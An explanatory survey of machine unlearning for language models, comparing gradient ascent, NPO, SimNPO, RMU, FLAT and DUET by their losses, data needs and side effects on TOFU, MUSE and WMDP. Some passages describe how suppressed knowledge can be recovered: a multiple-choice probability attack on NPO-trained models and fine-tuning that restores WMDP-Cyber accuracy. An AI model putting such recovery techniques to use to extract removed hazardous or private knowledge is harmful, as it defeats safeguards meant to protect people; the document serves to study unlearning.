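# What data unlearning methods need: forget inputs, forget responses and refusal responses

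## What unlearning is and which data it can require

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it stops producing, or no longer holds, chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The idea predates today's chatbots. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to privacy regulation and the need to remove specific training examples from systems already in use. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to continue or answer what a user types.

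People want such a model to forget for several reasons. Its training text may include phone numbers and email addresses that the model then repeats to strangers, and European law gives individuals a "right to be forgotten". A novelist may find that a company trained the model on her books without permission. A government may worry that the model could help someone make a pathogen. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) groups the field's motives similarly, under privacy, copyright and misuse.

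A database operator can meet a deletion request by deleting a row, but a language model has no such row. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes what a model learns from a text as spread across billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The obvious remedy is to remove the unwanted text from the training data and train a new model on the rest. Researchers judge every shortcut against this new model, the retraining target, because it was not trained on the text. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note that retraining takes a great deal of computation and requires the entire training set, which a firm that adapts somebody else's model will not usually have. Time is also a problem because European data-protection law allows 30 days for a removal request and requests keep arriving,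 as Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE*. Earlier research reduced the computation by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion meant retraining only the sub-models that had used the deleted data. Lizzo and Heck judge this impractical for a model already trained in the ordinary way.

The remaining option is to adjust the finished model, usually with a short extra round of training. This takes little compute, but it only approximates the retraining target, and a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) object that existing benchmarks test only a model's outputs and so cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

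This kind of adjustment needs data that identify what the model should forget. A person who asks a company to forget her gives only her name. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers usually turn such a request into a collection of texts about the person, called the forget set. The method determines what those texts must contain.

### The loss behind most methods

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a reply it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

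p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training works with the negative logarithm of this number, known as the cross-entropy loss or negative log-likelihood:

ℓ(y | x; θ) = −log p(y | x)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole answer has probability 0.36 and a loss of about 1.0. If a change to the model's weights cuts the last probability to 0.01, the answer's probability drops to 0.0072 and its loss rises to about 4.9. Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss on the training text, while the simplest unlearning methods change them to raise the loss on unwanted text.

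The loss takes a prompt and a response, which explains most of the data requirements. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses the question as the prompt and computes the loss only over the answer's tokens. Without an answer, the model would still assign probabilities to every possible next token, but there would be no target token to make more or less likely. A method built on this loss therefore needs a response, either an answer to suppress or a refusal to encourage. A query-only method, whose forget set contains only questions, has to get its training signal from another source, such as the outputs of a second model.

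Most methods fit one objective, which Prenkaj and colleagues write in roughly this form:

minimise over θ: [average of ℓ_f(y | x; θ) over D_f] + λ × [average of ℓ(y | x; θ) over D_r]

D_f is the forget set, and ℓ_f is a forget loss that falls as the model forgets. D_r is the retain set, which represents the knowledge the model should keep, and the second average is the retain loss. The retain loss is included because the model uses the same weights for everything else it can do, so a change aimed at one author can damage answers about another. λ sets how heavily training penalizes such damage. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and a very large λ leaves the model almost unchanged. Methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ_f.

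### The items a method may ask for

One question about a fictional writer, from Maini and colleagues' test set, is enough to illustrate every item. The refusal is also one of their wordings, and the retain question could be almost anything.

| Item | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forget input | x_f | "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" |
| Forget response | y_f | "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." |
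| Refusal response | y_e | "I do not know the answer." |
| Retain example | x_r, with or without y_r | "What is the capital of Australia?" "Canberra." |
| Reference model | none | A copy of the model from before unlearning, with its weights frozen |

The forget input is meant to elicit the knowledge without stating it. The forget response contains that knowledge, which makes it the most sensitive item in the table. The refusal response is the text the model should give instead. It can be specific to the question, or it can be a refusal template, which is a fixed wording used for many questions. Maini and colleagues use a hundred variants of "I do not know".

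Training on a forget response moves the model away from that response without specifying what it should say instead. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this untargeted unlearning, because the model's new answer is left unspecified and may be a wrong genre or a string of nonsense. Unlearning is targeted when a refusal response specifies the new answer.

Retain examples provide the data for the second half of the objective. Some methods need each example's question and answer, while others need only the question. The reference model also has to be available during training, although it is not data in the usual sense. A method can use it to measure how far the model being trained has drifted from the original, or to supply outputs for that model to imitate.

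### Test sets, and when a forget response is the true answer

In question-and-answer data, the forget response is the ground-truth (correct) answer to the forget question. All of TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has this form. Maini and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then ask an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) gives as 40, 200 or 400 pairs. Because the authors are fictitious, the model cannot have learned about them from other data, so producing the retraining target takes only a fresh round of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on the authors to be kept. TOFU's "forget quality" score is a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and this target. A high p-value, meaning no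 detectable difference, counts as good forgetting. A separate "model utility" score covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

A novel contains no question-answer pairs of this kind. MUSE-Books, one of two collections in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, has the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki as its retain set. A method can train on the novels directly and treat any passage as the forget response, with the preceding words, or nothing at all, as the prompt. This provides a forget response but no ground-truth answer, because there is no question. To test what knowledge remained in a model after unlearning, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write question-answer pairs from excerpts. For training, *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) used a small language model to turn the books into 100 factual questions, and generated an answer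 and a refusal for each so that competing methods could use them. In such a set, the generated answer is both the forget response and the ground-truth answer.

The gap is wider in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its questions are used only for testing, and the forget set consists of biology papers from the PubMed database and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The published version has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They cover knowledge close to weapons-making but leave out the most sensitive material. Guessing scores 25%, so a successful method lowers accuracy to about that level.

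Those documents may not contain the answers to the test questions. *SHRED* (2026) reports a search of the documents for longer keywords from each correct answer. The search found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model can therefore be trained on every forget document without being trained on the correct answer to a given test question, so a poor WMDP-Cyber score may be partly due to the forget set rather than the method.

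### Two measures

ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of a model's answer matches a reference answer. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it for judging automatic summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. TOFU uses recall, which is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference. MUSE uses the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of the model's words that are in the sequence. Unlearning should lower ROUGE-L on forget questions and leave it high on retain questions.

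ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the reference answer's wording a reply reproduces, so a correct reply can score lower than a wrong one. When the reference is the ten-word answer about Carmen Montenegro, a model that replies "Carmen Montenegro writes Historical Fiction" gives the correct genre, but its recall is 0.5. A model that repeats the full sentence but ends it with "Romance" gets the genre wrong, and its recall is 0.8. A low ROUGE-L score is therefore decent evidence that a model has stopped reproducing an answer, but weaker evidence about what knowledge it retains.

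MMLU is the usual test of whether unlearning has damaged knowledge the model should keep. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) presents it as 57 multiple-choice tasks, from elementary to professional level, and chance accuracy is again 25%. Researchers run it before and after unlearning and hope for the same score. The average can hide losses in particular subjects. In Li and colleagues' experiments with an early method called CUT, one model's overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its accuracy on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, fell steeply.

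### The published comparison of forget data

Zhong and colleagues proposed their own method, DUET (Distilled Unlearning from an Efficient Teacher), in January 2026, and compared its needs with those of six others:

- Gradient ascent (GA) raises the loss on the forget response.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the forget response less likely, but measures the change against the original model, which keeps the loss within bounds.
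- SimNPO is a variant of NPO without that comparison.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on forget text in a random direction.
- FLAT (forget-data-only loss adjustment) sets a template refusal against the forget response.
- Refusal training is ordinary training on questions paired with refusals.
- DUET trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that carries an instruction to refuse.

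Their table has three columns. They write y_l, for "losing", where the symbol here is y_f, and y_w, for "winning", where it is y_e.

| Method | Forget input x_f | Forget response y_f | Refusal response y_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | yes | yes | no |
| NPO | yes | yes | no |
| SimNPO | yes | yes | no |
| RMU | yes | yes | no |
| FLAT | yes | yes | yes |
| Refusal training | yes | no | yes |
| DUET | yes | no | no |

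In most cases, a method's loss determines which data it needs. GA, NPO and SimNPO need the text whose probability they lower. Refusal training raises the probability of a refusal, so it doesn't need the true answer. FLAT contrasts the refusal with the true answer, so it needs both. RMU's requirement is less clear because it acts on the model's internal activations and never scores an answer. DUET is the only one of these methods that needs only questions, so its users don't have to collect or write down the knowledge they want to remove.

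However, the comparison covers only forget data, so a method with a "no" in the last two columns may still have other requirements. DUET is the clearest example. According to the algorithm in the paper's appendix, it also needs a set of retain questions, a frozen copy of the model, and an instruction placed before each question the copy receives. For the Harry Potter books, the copy is instructed to answer as if it had never known the series. Someone has to write a good instruction for every new topic, because the trained model has only the copy's refusals to imitate.

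The table also omits reference models for the other methods. NPO and SimNPO have identical rows, although NPO needs the original model throughout training and SimNPO was designed to work without it. The table has no column for retain data either. Zhong and colleagues ran GA, NPO and RMU both with and without a retain set, so in practice each name covers two sets of requirements.

Methods based on reinforcement learning do not appear. These methods use a reward function to score the model's own answers, and train the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Prenkaj and colleagues describe one, PURGE, which penalises the model whenever its output mentions the target concept. Such a method may not need written answers or refusals, but it needs a rule for recognising the forbidden content, and writing that rule takes some knowledge of that content.

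## Methods that lower the probability of the forget response: GA, NPO and SimNPO

Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest method in Zhong and colleagues' comparison. NPO, and later SimNPO, were designed to lower the probability of the unwanted answer as GA does, but without damaging everything else. All three train on the forget response, so their users need a written copy of the knowledge they want to remove.

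### Gradient ascent

One GA step on the question about Carmen Montenegro runs as follows:

1. Join the question x_f and the answer y_f into one text and run the model on it.
2. At each position in the answer, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next.
3. Add the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is log p(y_f | x_f), which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed.
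4. Calculate how a small change in each weight would change this sum. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient.
5. Move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the sum, and so raises the loss.

Ordinary training differs only in the last step, where the weights move the opposite way. Since training software minimises, the GA objective is the log-probability itself:

L_GA(θ) = average over D_f of log p(y_f | x_f; θ)

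The GA, NPO and SimNPO losses can't be computed without the forget response y_f. The question is less essential. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* that the prompt can be empty when the aim is to forget a whole piece of code.

The forget response need not be a word-for-word copy of the training text. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested WMDP documents that a language model had rewritten and, in other runs, documents with added watermarks or randomly masked tokens. NPO caused about as much forgetting with the altered documents as with the originals, as long as the masking covered no more than roughly 30% of the tokens. This suggests that NPO can work for someone who has only a paraphrase of the unwanted text. It is weaker evidence that someone could black out the sensitive parts first,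 because random masking leaves most of those parts in place.

GA's main problem is that its objective, log p, falls without limit as the answer's probability p approaches 0. Every tenfold cut in p lowers the objective by about 2.3. Cutting p from 0.0005 to 0.00005, when the model has long since stopped giving the answer, therefore improves the objective as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.05.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses GA on a simple classifier. GA pushes down the correct answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. This factor is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so GA pushes hardest on answers that are already very unlikely. Because a language model uses the same weights for everything, these unnecessary updates harm its performance on other inputs.

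In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran GA on the chat model Llama-2-7B with 5% of TOFU as the forget set and saw what they call catastrophic collapse. Model utility dropped quickly to zero and the answers turned to gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, since a model that produces gibberish does not resemble the retraining target. With only 1% of TOFU to forget, GA gave its best result at the sixth training step and deteriorated sharply afterwards. A user could in principle stop training at the best step, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict which step that is.

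Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, traced the damage by comparing the direction of each GA update with the direction that would raise the loss on data the model should keep. The harm to the kept data was about as large as the effect on the forget data and happened at about the same time. The harm was greatest in the model's early layers, where the researchers believe general knowledge is stored.

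### NPO: a preference method without the preferred answer

NPO comes from a technique for training chatbots on human judgements, direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example has a prompt x, a response y_w that people preferred and a response y_l that they rejected. The loss is:

L_DPO(θ) = −(1/β) × average of log σ( β log [p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)] )

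Here p_ref is the probability under the reference model, β is a positive constant, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely, and the rejected response less likely, relative to the reference model.

A forget response fits naturally into the place of y_l, but an unlearning request supplies nothing for y_w. One option is to write a refusal there, which gives a method with heavier data needs. Zhang and colleagues instead deleted the y_w term, and what remains is negative preference optimization:

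L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) × average over D_f of log σ( −β log [p(y_f | x_f) / p_ref(y_f | x_f)] )

Because −log σ(−t) equals log(1 + e^t), the same loss has a simpler form:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) × average over D_f of log( 1 + [p(y_f | x_f) / p_ref(y_f | x_f)]^β )

Neither line contains a refusal. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes NPO as untargeted because it does not require anyone to specify what the model should answer instead. The forget response now appears twice, with its probability taken once under the model in training and once under the frozen copy.

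The 1 inside the logarithm provides the lower limit that GA lacks. As p(y_f | x_f) approaches 0 the loss approaches log 1, which is 0, and it can go no lower. The practical effect is easiest to see in the gradient. For each example, NPO's gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Suppose the original model assigns probability 0.5 to an answer, so that p_ref = 0.5 throughout. At the start p is also 0.5 and the weight is 1, as in GA. Once training has cut p to 0.05, the weight at β = 1 is 2 × 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.18. At β = 0.1 the same formula gives 2 × 0.741 / (0.741 + 0.933), or about 0.89. The table continues the example to smaller probabilities.

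| Current probability of the answer | GA weight | NPO weight, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.0005 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

After an answer's probability has fallen a hundredfold, NPO barely lowers it further at β = 1 but still pushes it down at three-quarters strength at β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's gradient becomes GA's as β shrinks to zero, so NPO's behaviour, and how much protection it gives a user, depend on the choice of β.

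A large β can reduce the weight too early, because p is the probability of the entire answer. If an answer has 20 tokens and each becomes 10% less likely, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.9^20, or about 12%, of its original value. At β = 1, that cuts the weight to about 0.22, even though each token is still nearly as likely as before. This may be why researchers often choose small values. Wang, Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5 for their TOFU tests, and other groups have used values as low as 0.05.

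For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues also proved how fast each method moves the model from its starting point. The distance grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but logarithmically under NPO, where taking ten times as many steps late in training adds only a fixed distance. The proof doesn't cover language models, but their 2024 TOFU runs followed the same pattern: NPO's forget quality levelled off, while GA's collapsed. When they added a retain loss to NPO, the model answered forget questions in fluent sentences with wrong facts, which is much closer to what a retrained model would do. These results were the best at the time and made NPO the method that later papers try to beat.

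### SimNPO: no reference model, but the same answer

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces two faults in NPO to p_ref. One, visible in the table's top row, is that NPO begins as plain GA, because the model in training starts as an exact copy of the reference model and every weight is therefore close to 1. In the paper's tests on TOFU, NPO lost more utility than SimNPO in these early rounds.

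NPO's other fault is in how it weights the forget examples. If two answers currently have the same probability, the one that the original model had memorised more firmly has the larger p_ref and therefore the smaller weight, so NPO's updates shrink sooner on the answers that most need unlearning. After an NPO run on 5% of TOFU, forget quality on the strongly memorised examples was close to zero. Answer length had a smaller effect. Forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half.

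Deleting p_ref from the weight formula does not help, because what is left is a constant, and a constant weight is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues replaced the comparison with the original model by a division by the answer's length. They borrowed the idea from SimPO, a version of DPO that needs no reference model. With |y_f| for the number of tokens in the answer, the loss is:

L_SimNPO(θ) = −(2/β) × average over D_f of log σ( −(β/|y_f|) × log p(y_f | x_f) − γ )

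The constant γ sets how strict the unlearning is, and is usually 0. In that case the weight on GA's gradient becomes:

w′ = (1/|y_f|) × 2p^(β/|y_f|) / (1 + p^(β/|y_f|))

With β = 4, a ten-token answer whose probability is again 0.5 starts with a weight of about 0.086, which falls to about 0.046 when the probability reaches 0.05. A forty-token answer with the same initial probability starts at only 0.024. SimNPO therefore gives more weight, from the first step, to short answers and to answers to which the model still assigns a high probability.

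To test this explanation under controlled conditions, Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on artificial number sequences, some to be forgotten and others to be kept. When some forget sequences were 5 steps long and others 20, NPO damaged the kept sequences more than SimNPO did before it forgot the short ones as thoroughly as a retrained model.

SimNPO needs the same data as NPO but no second model. It uses the probability and length of the forget response, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) specifies that the calculation covers only the answer's tokens.

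Researchers disagree about whether removing the reference model is wise. The reference model restrained NPO, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) objects that SimNPO's loss has no term to keep the model near its starting point. In that paper's experiments, SimNPO often drifted so far that utility fell severely, even with a retain loss. Fan and colleagues report a much smaller decline when unlearning 5% of TOFU, with utility falling from 0.62 to 0.58 for SimNPO and 0.57 for NPO. But TOFU's utility score averages several kinds of question, and their detailed results look worse. On questions about the invented authors whom the model should have remembered, ROUGE-L recall fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO. Both methods badly damaged knowledge close to the forget set, which makes the objection hard to dismiss.

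### Side effects of training against an answer

GA, NPO and SimNPO all lower the probability of the complete forget response, even though most of its tokens are not secret. The answer about Carmen Montenegro, for example, contains "writes", "in", "the" and "genre" as well as "Historical Fiction". *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Doe, whose job the model should forget. Training should make "carpenter" less likely as an answer to a question about him without changing the word's probability in a text about furniture.

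They tested for this effect with NPO on TOFU. In 100 passages of Wikipedia text, they found the places where a token from the forget set occurred and compared the probability that the unlearned model gave to that token with the probability from a model trained only on the retain set. NPO's probabilities were lower by 0.12 on average. Quite a few tokens went from nearly certain to nearly impossible, in passages that had nothing to do with TOFU's fictitious authors. Their own method, PMC, trains on answers sampled from the model and never on the forget response, and its differences centred on zero.

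Scholten and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could use the suppression to find the answer. If training makes the true answer unnaturally improbable, someone with a list of candidates could choose the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The researchers had ChatGPT select 84 TOFU questions with short factual answers and turn them into multiple-choice questions with four options each. The correct option was a paraphrase of the TOFU answer, so success could not depend on the exact sentence that NPO had trained against. They then scored each option by the probability the model assigned to it.

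With NPO, the lowest of the four probabilities was usually close to zero. The option with that probability was often the correct one, so choosing the least likely option gave high accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. PMC showed no such pattern. A model trained with NPO in this way will not state the answer but still distinguishes it from the alternatives, so anyone who can read the model's probabilities can recover it. A user who sees only the chatbot's replies could not run this attack directly.

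The effect is striking, but the evidence for it is limited. Both tests used one small model, Phi-1.5, and one training run per method. The multiple-choice test covers only 84 of the 400 forget questions, chosen by ChatGPT because they suited the format. Scholten and colleagues compared only NPO with PMC, and these methods differ in much more than their use of the forget response. Running SimNPO, or NPO with several values of β, would have shown whether the leak comes from training against the answer at all or from lowering its probability too far. The multiple-choice result has a plausible mechanism that would apply to all three methods, since each lowers the probability of the true answer and none has a term that stops this once the true answer is as unlikely as an ordinary wrong one.

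Unlearning program code causes similar damage on a larger scale. When Jiang and colleagues used GA, NPO and two methods that also need refusals to make models forget copyrighted code, all four achieved forget scores of around 90% but cut the models' general coding ability by more than 60%. The models refused to write code, repeated line breaks or produced programs with invalid syntax. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of code, where one misplaced symbol can stop a program from running. Shared tokens probably contribute too, because all four losses train against a copyrighted function token by token, and most of those tokens are brackets, keywords and line breaks that other programs also need.

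### Repairs and what they add to the data

Several later methods keep the forget response and change how strongly, or in which direction, training pushes against it.

The simplest fix for GA changes only how tokens are weighted. By the chain rule, the gradient of log p for a token is the gradient of p divided by p, so GA scales the gradient of p by 1/p, which grows as the token becomes less likely. Wang, Zhou and colleagues counteract this in weighted gradient ascent by weighting each token by p^α. With α = 5, a token at probability 0.9 has weight 0.59 and a token at 0.5 has weight 0.03, so training acts almost entirely on tokens that still have high probability. They also tried a version of NPO that computes the weight separately for each token of the answer. Weighted gradient ascent needs the same pairs of x_f and y_f as GA, and the token-wise version of NPO also needs the reference model.

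When 10% of TOFU was unlearned from Phi-1.5, with an added term to protect other knowledge, weighted gradient ascent barely reduced the model's utility, while GA reduced it to zero. Wang, Zhou and colleagues recommend weighted gradient ascent as the default, but their results on forgetting are mixed. On the 5% split, it made the forget answers much harder to extract from Llama-2-7B than NPO did, yet NPO's model was statistically closer to the retraining target. A method can evidently suppress an answer well and still leave a model that behaves differently from one never trained on it.

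GA doesn't specify where the lost probability should go, but PROD, a method by Jiang and colleagues, does. It removes the unwanted token from the original model's probabilities and trains the model towards what remains. If that token had probability 0.6 and two alternatives had 0.3 and 0.1, keeping the alternatives in the same proportion would give them 0.75 and 0.25. In their tests, PROD kept far more coding ability than the older methods for a similar degree of forgetting. It still needs y_f to identify the token to remove, as well as the original model's probabilities for the other tokens.

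*BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) leaves the forget loss unchanged but changes how training combines it with the retain loss. When NPO was run on news articles, the two gradients conflicted for most of the training, so adding them undid part of the forgetting. BLUR uses the full forget gradient and only the part of the retain gradient at right angles to it. If the forget gradient is (1, 0) and the retain gradient is (−0.5, 1), BLUR keeps (0, 1) from the retain gradient and drops the −0.5 that would have opposed forgetting. This requires no new kind of forget data, but it does need a retain set, which plain GA does not.

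Smoothed gradient ascent adds more data. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) pairs every forget example with K − 1 pieces of "normal" text. For TOFU, these are the most similar question-answer pairs from the retain set, or "I don't know" where nothing is similar enough. For news articles and Harry Potter, GPT-4o-mini writes harmless passages on similar subjects. This presumably means sending each forget passage to an outside company, which would be awkward if it contained somebody's private details.

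A constant r, the smoothing rate, sets the weights of the forget example and the normal texts in training. The forget example has weight −(1 − r(K − 1)/K) and each normal text has weight −r/K, where a negative weight means unlearning and a positive one means learning. At r = 0 the normal texts drop out and the method is GA. With K = 5 and r = −1, the weights are −1.8 for the forget example and +0.2 for each of the four normal texts, so the model learns harmless text while it unlearns the target. Oddly, a positive r makes the model mildly unlearn the normal texts too. Pang and colleagues derive a formula for the best r at each step, but the best value changes as the model changes, so in practice they choose one fixed value in advance by trial.

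The gains depend heavily on the model. On 1% of TOFU, the best smoothing rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 for OPT-2.7B, but no rate beat GA's 0.0068 for Llama-2-7B. When Pang and colleagues replaced the retain examples with text from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-2-7B improved to 0.27 but Phi-1.5 did worse. The choice of this data therefore matters at least as much as the formula.

Smoothed gradient ascent also doesn't reliably prevent collapse. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a value of 16 means that it does about as well as guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. OPT-2.7B scored about 16 before it unlearned Harry Potter. GA raised this to roughly 10^71. With smoothing, it was 670,000 at best, still worse than guessing at random from the model's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. On the MUSE news articles, GA reduced the score for knowledge the model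 should have kept from 55 to 0. With smoothing, the score was 1.9. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because they accept any score above zero, but a model that has lost over 95% of what it should have kept is of little use.

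## RMU and other methods that work on plain text

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, interferes with a model's computation partway through, whereas GA, NPO and SimNPO adjust its output probabilities. RMU trains on whole documents, such as scientific papers, so nobody has to write questions, answers or refusals for it. Zhong and colleagues still list it as needing a forget response, like GA.

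### How RMU works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. Researchers call these lists activations. A model with seven billion weights typically has about 30 layers and about 4,000 numbers in each list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Later layers get information about the text only through earlier layers' activations, so garbled activations at one layer affect everything after it.

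RMU garbles them on purpose, but only for text from the forget domain:

1. Choose a layer. Li and colleagues used layer 7 for the chat model Zephyr-7B and layer 15 for the larger Yi-34B.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each position in an activation, and scale the resulting list to length 1. This is the direction u, which stays the same throughout training. Multiply it by a constant c to get the target.
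3. Run a forget document through the model and measure how far each token's activation at the chosen layer is from the target.
4. Run a retain document through both the model and a frozen copy, and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Change the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it so that both distances shrink.

The two loss terms are:

L_forget(θ) = average over forget documents, and over the tokens t in each, of ‖h(t; θ) − c·u‖²

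L_retain(θ) = average over retain documents, and over the tokens t in each, of ‖h(t; θ) − h_ref(t)‖²

Here h(t; θ) is the activation of token t in the model being trained, h_ref(t) is its activation in the frozen copy, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. RMU minimises L_forget + α × L_retain.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the target was (6, 8). A forget token at (3, 1) would contribute 3² + 7² = 58 to the loss, and after training moved it to (5, 7), it would contribute 2. If a retain token drifted from (2, 2) to (2.1, 1.9), the squared distance would be only 0.02. But Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so this drift would add 24 to the loss.

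Li and colleagues chose a random direction after further tests of CUT, their earlier method, which steered activations towards those of a novice in the subject. The tests showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that the novice direction contributed nothing. The researchers attribute this to later layers having difficulty processing activations of unusual size.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on all forget tokens having the same target. For example, a model may be able to give the occupations of an author's father and mother. If RMU moves the activations for both parents to one point, the later layers can't distinguish them, so the model has to give the same occupation for both or none at all.

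Both effects may contribute, but the size of the target matters either way. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) found that the forget loss fails to converge when the activations are already longer than the target, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and last layers. Users therefore have to tune c for each model. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B.

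Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, also object to RMU's random direction because it disturbs every position in an activation, including those that harmless text relies on. Their variant, SRMU, compares average activations on forget and retain documents, then gives the largest targets to the positions that matter most for forgetting. It needs the same documents as RMU. However, their loss as written sets a target of zero for a position with no importance, so training would push that position towards zero rather than leave it alone. With Wikipedia text as the retain set, SRMU's advantage over RMU was slight.

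Li and colleagues concede that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. They trained simple classifiers to pick out correct WMDP answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance at every layer. But a model unlearned with an earlier version of the method recovered its accuracy on WMDP-Cyber when they fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget documents. That result is hard to interpret, because the same fine-tuning might also have raised the accuracy of a model that had never learned the subject.

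### Whether RMU needs a forget response

Unlike GA's loss, RMU's loss has no target tokens. It doesn't use the model's next-token predictions, so the computation can stop at the chosen layer. RMU would treat a document that names the wrong gene the same way as one that names the right gene. It also doesn't distinguish a question from its answer. Given the question and answer about Carmen Montenegro, it would push the activations for both "What genre" and "Historical Fiction" towards the target vector.

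The WMDP results also suggest that RMU doesn't depend on particular answers. The keyword search in *SHRED* found traces of the correct answer in the forget documents for fewer than half of the cybersecurity questions, yet RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to chance. RMU also cut accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, although it was supposed to spare that knowledge. We would expect both results if RMU acts on a whole subject.

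RMU needs undivided text that contains the unwanted knowledge, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and someone must collect and store it. Zhong and colleagues' table is right that RMU users need forget responses, if that term covers any text containing the unwanted knowledge. But the table has separate columns for forget inputs and forget responses, which suggests that RMU needs questions paired with correct answers. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe RMU as redirecting the representations of "forget-set inputs", which is closer to what the loss does.

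RMU might work as a query-only method, because its formula can be applied to a question as well as to a document. Zhong and colleagues trained the competing methods on the original documents and on question-answer pairs, and reported the better result for each method. Neither set-up shows how well RMU would work with questions alone. The researchers had already generated 200 questions for each WMDP subject, so testing this would have taken little extra work. If the result had been good, RMU would no longer need a tick for the forget response.

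### Documents and question-answer pairs

Refusal training, DPO and FLAT all use written refusals, which makes them hard to apply to plain documents. A paper on virus genetics, for example, contains no request that a model could refuse.

For this reason, Wang, Liu and colleagues (November 2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, left all three methods out of their WMDP experiments, saying that the methods require "dialogue-style forget data". They ran the three methods only on TOFU's question-answer pairs, but ran GA, NPO and RMU on both benchmarks. A user can always join a question and its answer into one text, but splitting a document into questions and answers takes work.

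Methods that need prompts and refusals can still be used on plain text if each document is split in two, with the first part as the prompt and a refusal as the response. FLAT's reported score on Harry Potter came from training on the raw books, according to the labels in Zhong and colleagues' results. But a model trained this way learns to interrupt a passage with "I don't know", and it may not respond the same way when a user asks a question.

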